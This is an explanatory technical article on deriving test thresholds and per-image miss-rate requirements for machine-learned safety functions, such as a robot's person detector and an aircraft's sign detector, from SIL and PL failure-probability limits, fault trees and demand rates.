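# Linking test thresholds for machine-learned safety functions to required failure probabilities

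## Safety functions, failure-probability levels and learned components

A robot arm in a factory often works within reach of people and must stop when someone comes too close. A trained image-recognition model can detect the person in a camera image, and a controller then stops the arm. Suppose a tester walks up to the robot 1,000 times, from different sides and in different clothes, and the robot stops every time. Whether this result justifies relying on the camera depends on how often the camera is allowed to fail, how often people come near the robot, and whether the tester's approaches resemble those on the factory floor.

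Functional safety is the field of engineering that sets such limits. It covers the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard (IEC, 2022). Standards for machinery, process plant and nuclear power apply the same approach to their own sectors. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) notes that many current standards do not consider machine learning directly. An engineer who wants to use a trained model therefore has to work out what a limit on dangerous failures means for a test on images.

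### Levels and their limits

A safety function brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there, for example by stopping the robot. A demand is an event that requires the function to act, such as a person approaching. A dangerous failure is one that prevents the function from acting when it is needed. If the camera misidentifies a coat rack as a person and stops the robot, the factory loses production time, but the failure is not dangerous in this sense.

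A complete requirement states both what the function must do and how reliably it must do it. In IEC's example, a valve on a pressure vessel must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and it must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. If every such rise in pressure would otherwise burst the vessel, this factor corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 150 per demand, because the vessel then ruptures only when the valve fails to open.

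Standards express the permitted failures in one of two measures, depending on how often demands arise. The average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) applies to functions that are rarely needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) applies to functions that face frequent demands or act continuously. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary at one demand a year. When demands are rare, the danger depends on whether the function is out of order at the moment of the demand. When they are frequent, a demand soon follows a fault, so the frequency of faults is a fair measure of the danger. The robot's camera falls under PFH because people walk past it many times in a shift.

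IEC 61508 sorts the limits into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, has five performance levels, PL a to PL e, and applies only where demands come more than once a year. The table combines the SIL bands listed by itemis, a software company, with the PL bands from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. Each band includes its lower end but not its upper end.

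| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous), per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| PL e | none | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| PL d | none | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| PL c | none | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PL b | none | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| PL a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

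In terms of PFH, PL e matches SIL 3, PL d matches SIL 2, and PL b and PL c divide the SIL 1 band between them. If a risk assessment calls for PL d at the robot, the function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. A million hours is about 114 years of non-stop running for one robot, or about six weeks for a thousand robots. The limit therefore makes a practical difference even though no single owner could check it.

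Meeting the required failure probability is only part of achieving a safety level. The equipment maker ABB describes the evidence for a SIL as far more than quantitative, because hardware arrangement and development quality also count. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, observe that all functional-safety standards now combine structural requirements with estimates of failure frequency. The older machinery standard, EN 954, had no such estimates.

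Road vehicles and aircraft use levels of another kind. The automotive safety integrity levels of ISO 26262, ASIL A to D, set development measures and, at the higher levels, numerical targets for hardware failures. In aviation, a development assurance level (DAL) sets only how rigorous the development must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the severity of a failure's effects determines both the DAL and a separate numerical objective. For a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

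### Random and systematic failure

The numbers in the table cover fewer failures than they seem to, because the standards divide failures into two categories and calculate a rate for only one.

A random hardware failure happens when a part degrades. A large number of relays will fail at a predictable rate, although nobody can predict when a given relay will wear out. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation, and only changing these can eliminate it. For example, a program that mishandles a certain sensor reading will do so every time that reading occurs. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions from IEC 61508 and warns that "random" does not have its statistical meaning there: "It means that your kit breaks."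 Any failure of a safety-related system other than a random hardware failure counts as systematic.

According to a note in the standard, engineers can predict hardware failure rates with reasonable accuracy but cannot easily predict the events that lead to systematic failures. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the consultancy exida, reports from the committee discussions that the committee saw no need for a systematic failure rate because a change could fix such a failure permanently.

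Hardware therefore gets a failure rate, while software gets a list of development measures (reviews, tests, documentation and so on) that grows with the level. For example, DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) describes four steps for machinery software, covering PL a and b together, PL c, PL d and PL e. Pai notes that aviation guidelines go further and deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. To claim that a conventional program "meets SIL 3" is to claim that people developed it in the way that level requires, not that anyone has measured it failing less than once in ten million hours.

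The calculation omits systematic failures, but that does not make them rare. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents that involved control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44 per cent of them, in design and implementation in 15 per cent, and in installation and commissioning in 6 per cent. Well over half of the incidents therefore had a primary cause that arose before the system went into service. The sample is small, and the study sorts causes by project phase, so it gives no direct count of systematic failures. However, specification mistakes are systematic by definition, and they caused more of these incidents than mistakes in any other phase.

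Some practitioners have never accepted the omission. exida's webinar *All Systematic Failures are Random* (2016) argues that any real failure may keep a safety system from doing its job, so those who collect failure data should count every failure until new records show that a change in procedure has eliminated that type. This objection applies directly to learned components, whose errors nobody expects to eliminate, although it was not made about machine learning.

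### The failure probability of a trained model

The processor that runs a trained model wears out, and engineers can give it a failure rate in the usual way. That rate has no bearing on whether the model, which does not wear out, recognises a person in a dark coat. Pai points out that a model that has stopped learning is deterministic, meaning that an identical input always produces the same response. Its errors are therefore systematic. If it misses the person in a given image, it will miss that person whenever the image recurs.

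The software treatment also fits learned models poorly. Developers check a conventional program against a specification and correct the deviations they find. For a model that finds people in images, nobody can specify in pixels what a person looks like. The data serve as the specification, and the National Academies observe that it is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. They also conclude that machine-learned perception systems will never be perfect and that verification has to rely on testing. Developers may carry out every measure on the list and still release a model that they know will make errors.

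The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, counts as excellent for a learned model, while critical subsystems have to achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because the 5 per cent is a share of images, the 10⁻⁹ has no stated unit, and sorting photographs into categories is a different task from noticing a person near a robot. It still shows that nobody can treat a model's errors as negligible, but a more exact comparison requires a clearly defined failure probability.

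Determinism does not rule out such a probability, because the inputs vary. People approach the robot at times and in postures that nobody can foresee, and the light changes. The randomness comes from the factory floor, and the model converts it into a random sequence of right and wrong responses. Pai defines the probability of failure of a model $f$ as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

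Here $X$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that the input $x$ occurs. The term $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model's response to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum is the total probability of the inputs on which the model errs, which equals the long-run share of wrong responses.

Under this definition, a model's failure probability depends on its operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose the model only ever receives three images: a person standing upright (90 per cent of the time), a person crouching (9 per cent) and a person half hidden by a pallet (1 per cent). If it misses only the half-hidden person, its failure probability is 0.01. In a warehouse where half-hidden people make up 5 per cent of the images, the same model has a failure probability of 0.05. A supplier therefore cannot print the failure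 probability on a data sheet, as a relay manufacturer prints a failure rate, without also stating the profile.

Pai's sum counts every wrong response, false alarms included. For the robot only the misses are dangerous, so the quantity of interest is the miss rate, the proportion of cases with a person present in which the model fails to detect the person:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D} m(x)\,\Pr(x)}{\sum_{x \in D} \Pr(x)}$$

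$D$ contains the inputs that show a person, and $m(x)$ is 1 if the model misses that person and 0 otherwise. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define a model's true accuracy similarly, as an average over all the images it could receive. They allow for weights, which may reflect how likely an image is or how much harm an error on it would do. Without weights, a scene that occurs once a decade has the same influence on the average as one that occurs every morning. Testers have to estimate either version from a sample, because there are too many possible images to compute it exactly. Goldman and Tsotsos cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of 1,200-by-1,200-pixel images that a camera could capture.

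Pai and Khlaaf disagree about whether the estimate belongs in a safety calculation. Pai holds that it does, because a component that fails to meet its requirements can contribute to a hazard, and its performance targets should follow from the numerical objective for the aircraft. He expects regulators to eventually demand this of learned components. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against carrying over techniques that assume random failures. In her view, measuring software safety this way is technically infeasible, and the attempt does not help uncover the design faults that cause systematic failures. She considers machine-learning models even less suited to such techniques than ordinary software.

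Pai and Khlaaf disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Pai discusses a fixed network that recognises no-entry signs at airports. Khlaaf's concern extends to general-purpose models such as GPT-3, whose possible uses have no defined boundary, so there is no profile over which to take the sum. She proposes specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. This removes one obstacle to defining the number, but somebody still has to find out how often each input occurs within those conditions.

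Her other objection, that different faults can produce the same miss rate, is harder to answer. A miss rate of one in a thousand may mean that the model occasionally misses people for no apparent reason, or that it never detects anyone in a particular kind of protective suit. In the second case, a worker wearing that suit is in far greater danger, but an engineer who has only the miss rate will not find the fault.

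However, this hardly justifies leaving the model's misses out of the calculation, though it is a reason to look for their causes as well. Omitting them in effect treats their probability as zero. The old argument for omitting systematic failures was that they could be fixed permanently once found, but no one claims this about the errors of an image-recognition model.

An engineer who accepts the number then has to derive a test from the PL d limit. The limit applies to the whole safety function, so the camera hardware, the controller and the brakes each use up part of it, and the rest is the error budget for the model. Dividing this hourly budget by the number of times people approach the robot per hour gives the permitted probability of missing one approach. The permitted miss rate for a single image is different, because the camera takes many pictures during an approach and the system may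 require several detections before it stops the arm. This miss rate, together with a confidence level, determines how many test cases the tester needs and how many misses the model may make and still pass. If people come near the robot ten times an hour, the 1,000 successful approaches cover only as many demands as arise in 100 hours of operation, while the limit for PL d is one dangerous failure in a million hours.

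## From a tolerable hazard rate to an error budget for the learned component

To derive the limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, engineers first decide how often an injury of a given severity may happen, then how often the situation that leads to it may arise, and then how often each part of the safety function may fail. They set the learned component's error budget last, so a mistake at any earlier step carries through to the number that its testers have to demonstrate.

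### The tolerable hazard rate

IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on the reasoning behind SIL and PL assignments, starts from a tolerable risk limit. IEC defines this limit as the accepted risk from a given hazard, expressed as a rate of harm of a specified severity. Other parameters, including people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, connect the limit to the safety function.

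For the robot, the hazardous situation is an arm that keeps moving while a person is within reach. Suppose the assessors accept one serious injury from this cause in ten million hours of operation, and suppose a person in this situation fails to get clear in one case out of ten. The situation may then arise at a rate of at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{0.1} = 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

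This is the tolerable hazard rate, a term best known from railway engineering. In the example it equals the upper limit for SIL 2 and PL d. Both inputs are judgements, and if workers are half as nimble as the assessors assumed, the tolerable rate halves. Many machine builders never write these numbers down because they read the SIL or PL off a risk graph or risk matrix, which uses categories such as slight and serious injury. IEC also accepts that other considerations often modify or override the quantitative approach for good reasons.

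### The fault tree and its shares

A fault tree divides the tolerable rate among the parts of the system. The hazard stands at the top of the diagram, the failures of individual parts stand at the bottom, and gates connect them. Under an OR gate, any one of the failures is enough to cause the event above it. Under an AND gate, all of them have to be present together. For two independent failures with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

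$$P_{\text{OR}} = p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2 \qquad\qquad P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2$$

With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the OR gate gives 0.002998 and the AND gate gives 0.000002. The product is so small that engineers usually leave it out of the OR formula and add the two probabilities.

Failure frequencies also add under an OR gate. Under an AND gate, the engineer has to multiply the frequency of one failure by the probability that the other part is already out of order, because multiplying two frequencies would give a result in "per hour squared". Suppose two relays each fail 10⁻⁴ times per hour and a failed relay is replaced after ten hours. Each relay is then out of order with a probability of about 10⁻³. Since either relay may fail first, both are out of order together about 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

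The robot's camera, computer, model and brakes form a chain in which any single failure leaves the arm moving, so an OR gate combines their failures. According to the manual page Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, the engineer adds the PFH values of the products in the chain, and the sum must not exceed the limit for the required level. For a SIL 2 function, the designers might divide 10⁻⁶ per hour as follows.

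| Part of the safety function | Share, per hour |
|---|---|
| Camera hardware | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Computer and controller hardware | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brakes | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned component | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Margin | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The calculation fixes the total allowed failure rate, and the designers decide how to divide it. In practice, the hardware values come from suppliers, and the usual procedure does not reserve a share for the learned component. Lundteigen's university chapter on machinery safety gives the steps for the machinery standard IEC 62061: determine the required SIL, determine the constraints on the architecture, calculate the PFH and compare it with the requirement. The calculated PFH covers only random hardware failures, so a design whose hardware alone reaches 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would pass, even though it leaves the model only a tenth of its share in the table.

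A second sensor that can also stop the arm would add an AND gate and enlarge the detector's budget, provided the two sensors do not tend to miss the same people.

### From failures per hour to failures per demand

A camera can break at any hour of the day, whether or not anyone is near the robot. The model can only miss a person who is there. Its dangerous failure is therefore an AND of two events: a person approaches, and the model misses that person. If people approach at a rate of $D$ per hour and the model misses an approach with probability $p$, it produces $D \times p$ dangerous failures per hour on average. With a budget of $B$ per hour, this gives

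$$p \le \frac{B}{D}$$

The formula depends only on the long-run average of misses, so the misses need not be independent. It still applies if the model misses the same worker five times in one afternoon and then misses nobody for years.

The learned component in the example has a budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, half the SIL 2 limit. If people approach four times an hour, it may fail in at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ of the approaches, or one in eight million. If an identical robot stands in a closed cell that a technician enters once every hundred hours, its detector may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the approaches, or one in 20,000. The table extends the calculation to other levels, again allocating half of the limit to the detector.

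| Demand rate | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten an hour | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Four an hour | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One an hour | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One in a hundred hours | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A detector for a SIL 3 function in the closed cell is allowed to fail in a larger proportion of approaches than a detector for a SIL 1 function beside a busy walkway (5 × 10⁻⁶ against 1.25 × 10⁻⁶). One step on the SIL scale changes the requirement by a factor of 10, while the two demand rates in the example differ by a factor of 400. The detector's share of the limit matters much less, since cutting it from a half to a tenth tightens the requirement by a factor of five. An engineer therefore needs more than a rough idea of the demand rate, as well as the SIL, to work out what the model has to achieve.

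The demand rate can also change after the robot enters service. If the factory opens a new walkway and approaches rise from four to forty an hour, a model that exactly met its budget will now produce 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, five times the limit for the whole function. The model itself has not changed, and the failure rates of the camera and brakes stay roughly the same, so a hardware calculation would not reveal the problem.

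Engineers also have to define what counts as one demand. A worker who stands beside the robot for ten minutes and leans in twenty times could count as one demand or twenty. Either definition can work, but the testers and the people who estimate the demand rate must use the same one, or the budget will be wrong by a factor of twenty.

Functions on the PFD scale do not need the conversion. The two scales nearly agree at the boundary between them, one demand a year. Dividing the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour by this demand rate, 1/8,760 per hour, gives 0.0088, close to the upper PFD limit of 0.01 for the same level.

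### The rule for safety-related sensors

*Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 62998-1, 2019) already turns a PFH limit into a probability of correct output. It covers sensors that protect people, including sensors that classify objects, where product standards lack the necessary provisions. IEC wrote it because the general functional-safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect a person in rain, dust or poor light. Its definition of a failure to danger includes detecting the person only after the stated response time.

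Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, apply the specification to learned components. They argue that such a component resembles a sensor because its output also varies with the environment. The probability $P$ of a correct output has to satisfy

$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

where $L$ is the upper PFH limit and $D$ is the demand rate. This is the conversion from the previous example, written in terms of success instead of failure, except that $L$ is the limit for the entire function. A detector that only just satisfies the rule uses up the whole limit. An engineer who puts the detector and the brakes into one fault tree therefore has to replace $L$ with the detector's share.

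The specification sorts sensors into six performance classes, A to F, each with a minimum value of $P$. Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce these values and state that class E corresponds to SIL 3. The SIL 3 limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour and class E permits a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which implies four demands an hour. The table repeats this calculation for the other classes, pairing them with the levels in ascending order. These pairings are inferred, since the paper gives only the one for class E.

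| Class | Permitted failure probability | Level and PFH limit | Implied demand rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | PL a, 10⁻⁴ | one a day |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | PL b, 10⁻⁵ | one an hour |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | one an hour |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, 10⁻⁶ | four an hour |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e or SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ | four an hour |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ | four an hour |

The round demand rates make the pairings plausible. In any case, a class is valid only for the demand rate it assumes. If forty people an hour pass a class E sensor that just meets the class minimum, the sensor fails dangerously up to 10⁻⁶ times per hour, ten times the SIL 3 limit.

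Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate the rule with a model that estimates the distance to an object. They count an output as correct if its error stays within a permitted range, and they assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. Class E then requires the permitted range to extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side. For a model whose estimates have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, that is 28 centimetres, which the designer can add to the distance at which the robot stops. The calculation is easy because the normal distribution gives a probability even for errors that nobody has observed. But a trained model may estimate most distances to within a few centimetres and occasionally mistake the wall behind a person for the person, and a normal curve fitted to the ordinary errors does not reflect the probability of such a mistake.

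The 2019 edition is still in force, and IEC says its text will stay unchanged until 2027. A full international standard is due to replace it. The committee circulated a draft, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), in February 2026. According to the project record for IEC's *Safety of machinery*, the draft was approved on 15 May 2026 to proceed to a final draft, which is forecast for 26 February 2027. The 2026 draft keeps a table of minimum probabilities, and the committee's list of significant changes does not mention the values. The draft also makes a small change that matters for trained models, dropping a note in the 2019 definition of "failure" that excludes items consisting only of software.

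### Error bounds from learning theory

Testers can count a model's errors on a finite set of cases, but the fault tree needs the error probability for all the cases still to come. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed to bridge the gap with generalization error bounds. These are results from learning theory that limit how much worse a model can be on new cases than on the cases it learned from. A typical bound has the form

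$$\text{Error}_{\text{true}}(h) \le \text{Error}_{\text{emp}}(h) + f(H, S, \delta)$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, $H$ is the set of all models that training could have produced, and $S$ is the training set. The empirical error is the share of wrong answers on $S$. The inequality holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

In Kaindl and Kramer's procedure, developers train the model, estimate its errors in controlled experiments and calculate the bound. If the bound is too high, they add data and train again. Once it is low enough, safety engineers include it in the hazard analysis, together with the probability that the computer itself fails, and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate. They use the bound rather than the measured error because it is more cautious. Kaindl and Kramer caution that developers will want to add unusual cases that the model got wrong, and that hand-picking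 data this way can violate the bound's assumption that training and future cases come from the same distribution.

The proposal was a vision paper without a worked system, and the bounds available at the time could not have supported one. The term $f$ grows with the variety of models in $H$, and a deep network can represent so many functions that the classical bounds are too high to be useful, even for networks that perform very well on new data. Newer bounds, which make use of the fact that many trained networks can be compressed, came closer, but Kaindl and Kramer reported that they still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. They found the bounds promising for choosing among candidate models, since models with lower bounds tended to have lower errors, but a fault tree requires the value itself. If $f$ equals 0.01, a model with no observed errors has a bound of 0.01,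 which is 80,000 times the robot's budget of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷.

Better theory alone would not close a gap of this size, because a few thousand examples are too few to distinguish an error probability of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻⁵. Testing on fresh cases avoids at least part of the problem. Because those cases did not influence the training, the calculation does not depend on the variety of models in $H$, though it is still limited by how many cases the testers can collect.

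### Errors that cause no harm

The budget so far treats every missed approach as dangerous, which is arguably too strict. Goldman and Tsotsos concede that many of an image classifier's errors in a self-driving car may not be catastrophic and that other subsystems could catch some of them. They still hold that the classifier needs a maximum failure rate, so the task is to work out which errors count towards it.

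*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for road vehicles. According to the paper, safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, tended to omit the step linking the model's performance to the vehicle's safety. One published template included the sample claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template gave no argument for how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

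Their method starts with a limit on the probability of crashes that perception errors cause, and treats this limit as a risk budget. Engineers divide it among hazardous situations, such as a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. For each situation they identify the sequences of perception errors that could lead to a crash. A missed vehicle within 20 metres may belong to such a sequence, while a missed vehicle far down the road may not. The crash probability for the situation is then a product of three factors:

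$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{crash} \mid \text{errors, situation}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{situation})$$

Salay and colleagues calculate with probabilities per snapshot of the drive, but the product also works per hour. Suppose left turns are allowed to cause 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, the car makes two such turns an hour, and one in ten error sequences leads to a crash because the others are too brief to affect the turn. The model may then produce an error sequence in 10⁻⁷ / (2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the turns. The factor of 0.1 accounts for harmless errors and needs its own evidence, which Salay and colleagues suggest gathering by simulating many turns, injecting perception errors at random and counting the crashes. Engineers without such evidence can set the factor to 1, as Salay and colleagues do in their case study, which lowers the permitted probability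 to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per turn.

The method also reserves part of the budget for situations that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest that a catalogue of crash types from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, could justify a remainder of 0.6 per cent. They acknowledge that this assumes data on crashes by human drivers carry over to automated vehicles. The assumption is weak for a learned component, which may fail where human drivers have no difficulty.

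Within a situation, engineers can divide the budget again by conditions that make perception harder. If heavy rain falls during 5 per cent of the left turns and the model errs in 10⁻⁷ of the dry ones, it may err in 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ of the rainy ones and still average 5 × 10⁻⁷. A passenger in the rain then runs a risk 81 times as high. Khlaaf's objection that one miss rate can stand for very different faults applies to this average too, but here the engineers have had to write down a separate rate for rain, so anyone who reviews the safety case can see the imbalance.

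The severity of the possible harm affects the size of the error budget. The robot's tolerable rate already refers to serious injury, so its designers cannot relax the detector's target a second time on the grounds that some injuries would be slight. They can instead set a separate budget for each severity level. Salay and colleagues propose parallel arguments for each level, with the situation defined differently in each. In the left turn, a faster oncoming car makes the crash more severe and reduces the number of missed images needed to cause it. The strictest budget therefore applies to the version of the turn in which the fewest missed images can cause a crash.

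*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds severity into the requirements. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise even when no part has broken. The method uses a model of collision severity to set limits on errors in an object's estimated state, and a separate Bayesian model to set limits on errors about whether the object exists. It then divides the requirements among components by their Shapley values. In game theory, a group member's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. This gives designers a reproducible rule for the shares, whereas the robot's detector was assigned one half without such a rule.

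An engineer can easily count exposure twice. Suppose the robot's assessors had also argued that people are near the arm for only a tenth of the time, and had therefore relaxed the limit from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is reasonable for a random hardware fault that the system quickly detects, because nine out of ten such faults occur and are detected while nobody is there. But a model can miss a person only when one is there, so the rate of approaches already accounts for the time when people are absent. An engineer who divides the relaxed limit by that rate takes credit for their absence a second time, and serious injuries could then reach ten times the rate that the assessors accepted. This error violates the logical independence of the parameters, which IEC lists among the basic principles of the assignment. To avoid it, the engineer has to know how the assessors arrived at the level,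 which can't be inferred from the level alone.

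## From an error budget per event to a miss rate per image

The robot's error budget of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ applies to a whole approach, but the model processes one image at a time. At ten images a second, a person who walks for two seconds before coming within reach appears in 20 images. If one detection is enough to stop the arm, the function fails only when the model misses the person in all 20. The model may therefore miss people in many images and still protect almost everyone, as long as the misses do not cluster in the same approach.

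### The confirmation threshold

Designers choose a window of $n$ images, short enough that the equipment still has time to act. They also choose a confirmation threshold $k$, the number of detections within the window that the system requires before it treats an object as present. The system overlooks the object when the window contains fewer than $k$ detections, which means at least $n-k+1$ misses. Suppose the model misses each image with the same probability $p$, regardless of what happened on the other images. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and

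$$P(\text{event missed}) = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways of placing $i$ misses among $n$ images, and the remaining factors give the probability of each arrangement. With three images, a threshold of two and a miss rate of 0.1, the system overlooks the object if it misses it in two or all three images. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With a threshold of one, the probability falls to 0.001, but then a single false detection stops the machine.

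### A runway-sign detector

Pai does this calculation for an aircraft emergency braking system. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network detects No Entry signs, and a post-processing step checks whether enough images contain one. If so, the system warns the crew that they are close to a restricted area. It can also brake by itself, but the calculation covers only the warning. Pilots still watch for the signs themselves, so a malfunction of the warning counts as a minor failure, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

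The top event in the fault tree is a malfunction of the warning, which may be missing when the crew needs it or appear when they do not. The causes below it are a malfunction of the cockpit's warning system, a malfunction of the braking controller and random hardware failures elsewhere. The controller malfunctions if the learned component gives it a wrong output. Pai leaves errors in conventional software out of the tree, as is usual in aviation, but includes the model's errors.

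*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier assessment of the same system, sets the budget for missed signs at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the budget for one taxi operation in which a sign is present is half of this, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The aircraft's speed limits the time window for detection. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and then needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The window holds 12 images, or roughly ten a second.

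Pai requires six detections among the 12 images, in any order, so seven misses are enough to suppress the warning. Setting the binomial formula equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives a permitted miss rate of about 0.124 per image. The requirement is stricter, at 0.1, and the difference leaves room for error when testers estimate the miss rate from a sample. At 0.1 the formula gives

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, 0.1^i \times 0.9^{12-i} \approx 5.0 \times 10^{-5}$$

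This is a quarter of the budget. A model that misses the sign in one image out of ten would cause the system to miss only one sign in 20,000.

Other thresholds would also meet the budget. The table gives the highest miss rate that each allows with 12 images. The last column assumes that the model also reports a sign in 5 per cent of images without one, a figure chosen only for illustration. All values assume independent errors.

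| Detections required | Misses that suppress the warning | Highest permitted miss rate | Probability of confirming a sign that is not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.17 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 12 | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With a threshold of one, a model could miss almost half of all images and still be acceptable, but nearly half of the empty windows would trigger a warning. A threshold of 12 practically rules out false warnings but requires an almost perfect model. Thresholds in the middle keep both errors rare.

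Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and a miss rate of at most 0.19. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution, an approximation to the binomial, with limited justification. The binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for their values, twice the budget. To stay within the budget with a threshold of five, the miss rate could be at most about 0.17.

Pai also limits the proportion of misses within a window to 0.187, which is the average proportion plus one standard deviation for a model with a miss rate of 0.1. This limit has to apply to the average over many windows. If it applied to every window, it would allow at most two misses in 12, and a model that exactly meets the required miss rate would exceed it in about 11 per cent of windows.

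### Misses on the same sign

The 12 images show one sign, in the same light, from positions that differ by less than 20 metres. If dirt or glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose the model misses every tenth sign in all 12 images and detects the other signs in every image. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, so it meets the requirement. But the system overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

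Even this is not the worst arrangement, because seven misses are enough. If every overlooked sign accounted for exactly seven misses, the same miss rate would be enough to lose 17 per cent of the signs. A general bound follows from this reasoning. A window contains $np$ misses on average, and every failed window uses up at least $n-k+1$ of them, so

$$P(\text{event missed}) \le \frac{np}{n-k+1}$$

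The bound holds for any dependence between images. To stay within 2 × 10⁻⁴ under this bound, the sign detector would need a miss rate of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, about a thousandth of the rate allowed under the binomial formula.

The difference is larger still for the robot. With the same window and threshold, its budget of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ permits a miss rate of 0.041 per image if the misses are independent, but only 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ without that assumption. Nearly all of the window's apparent benefit therefore comes from assuming independence. Under that assumption, the robot's permitted miss rate is only three times lower than the aircraft's, although its budget is 1,600 times smaller.

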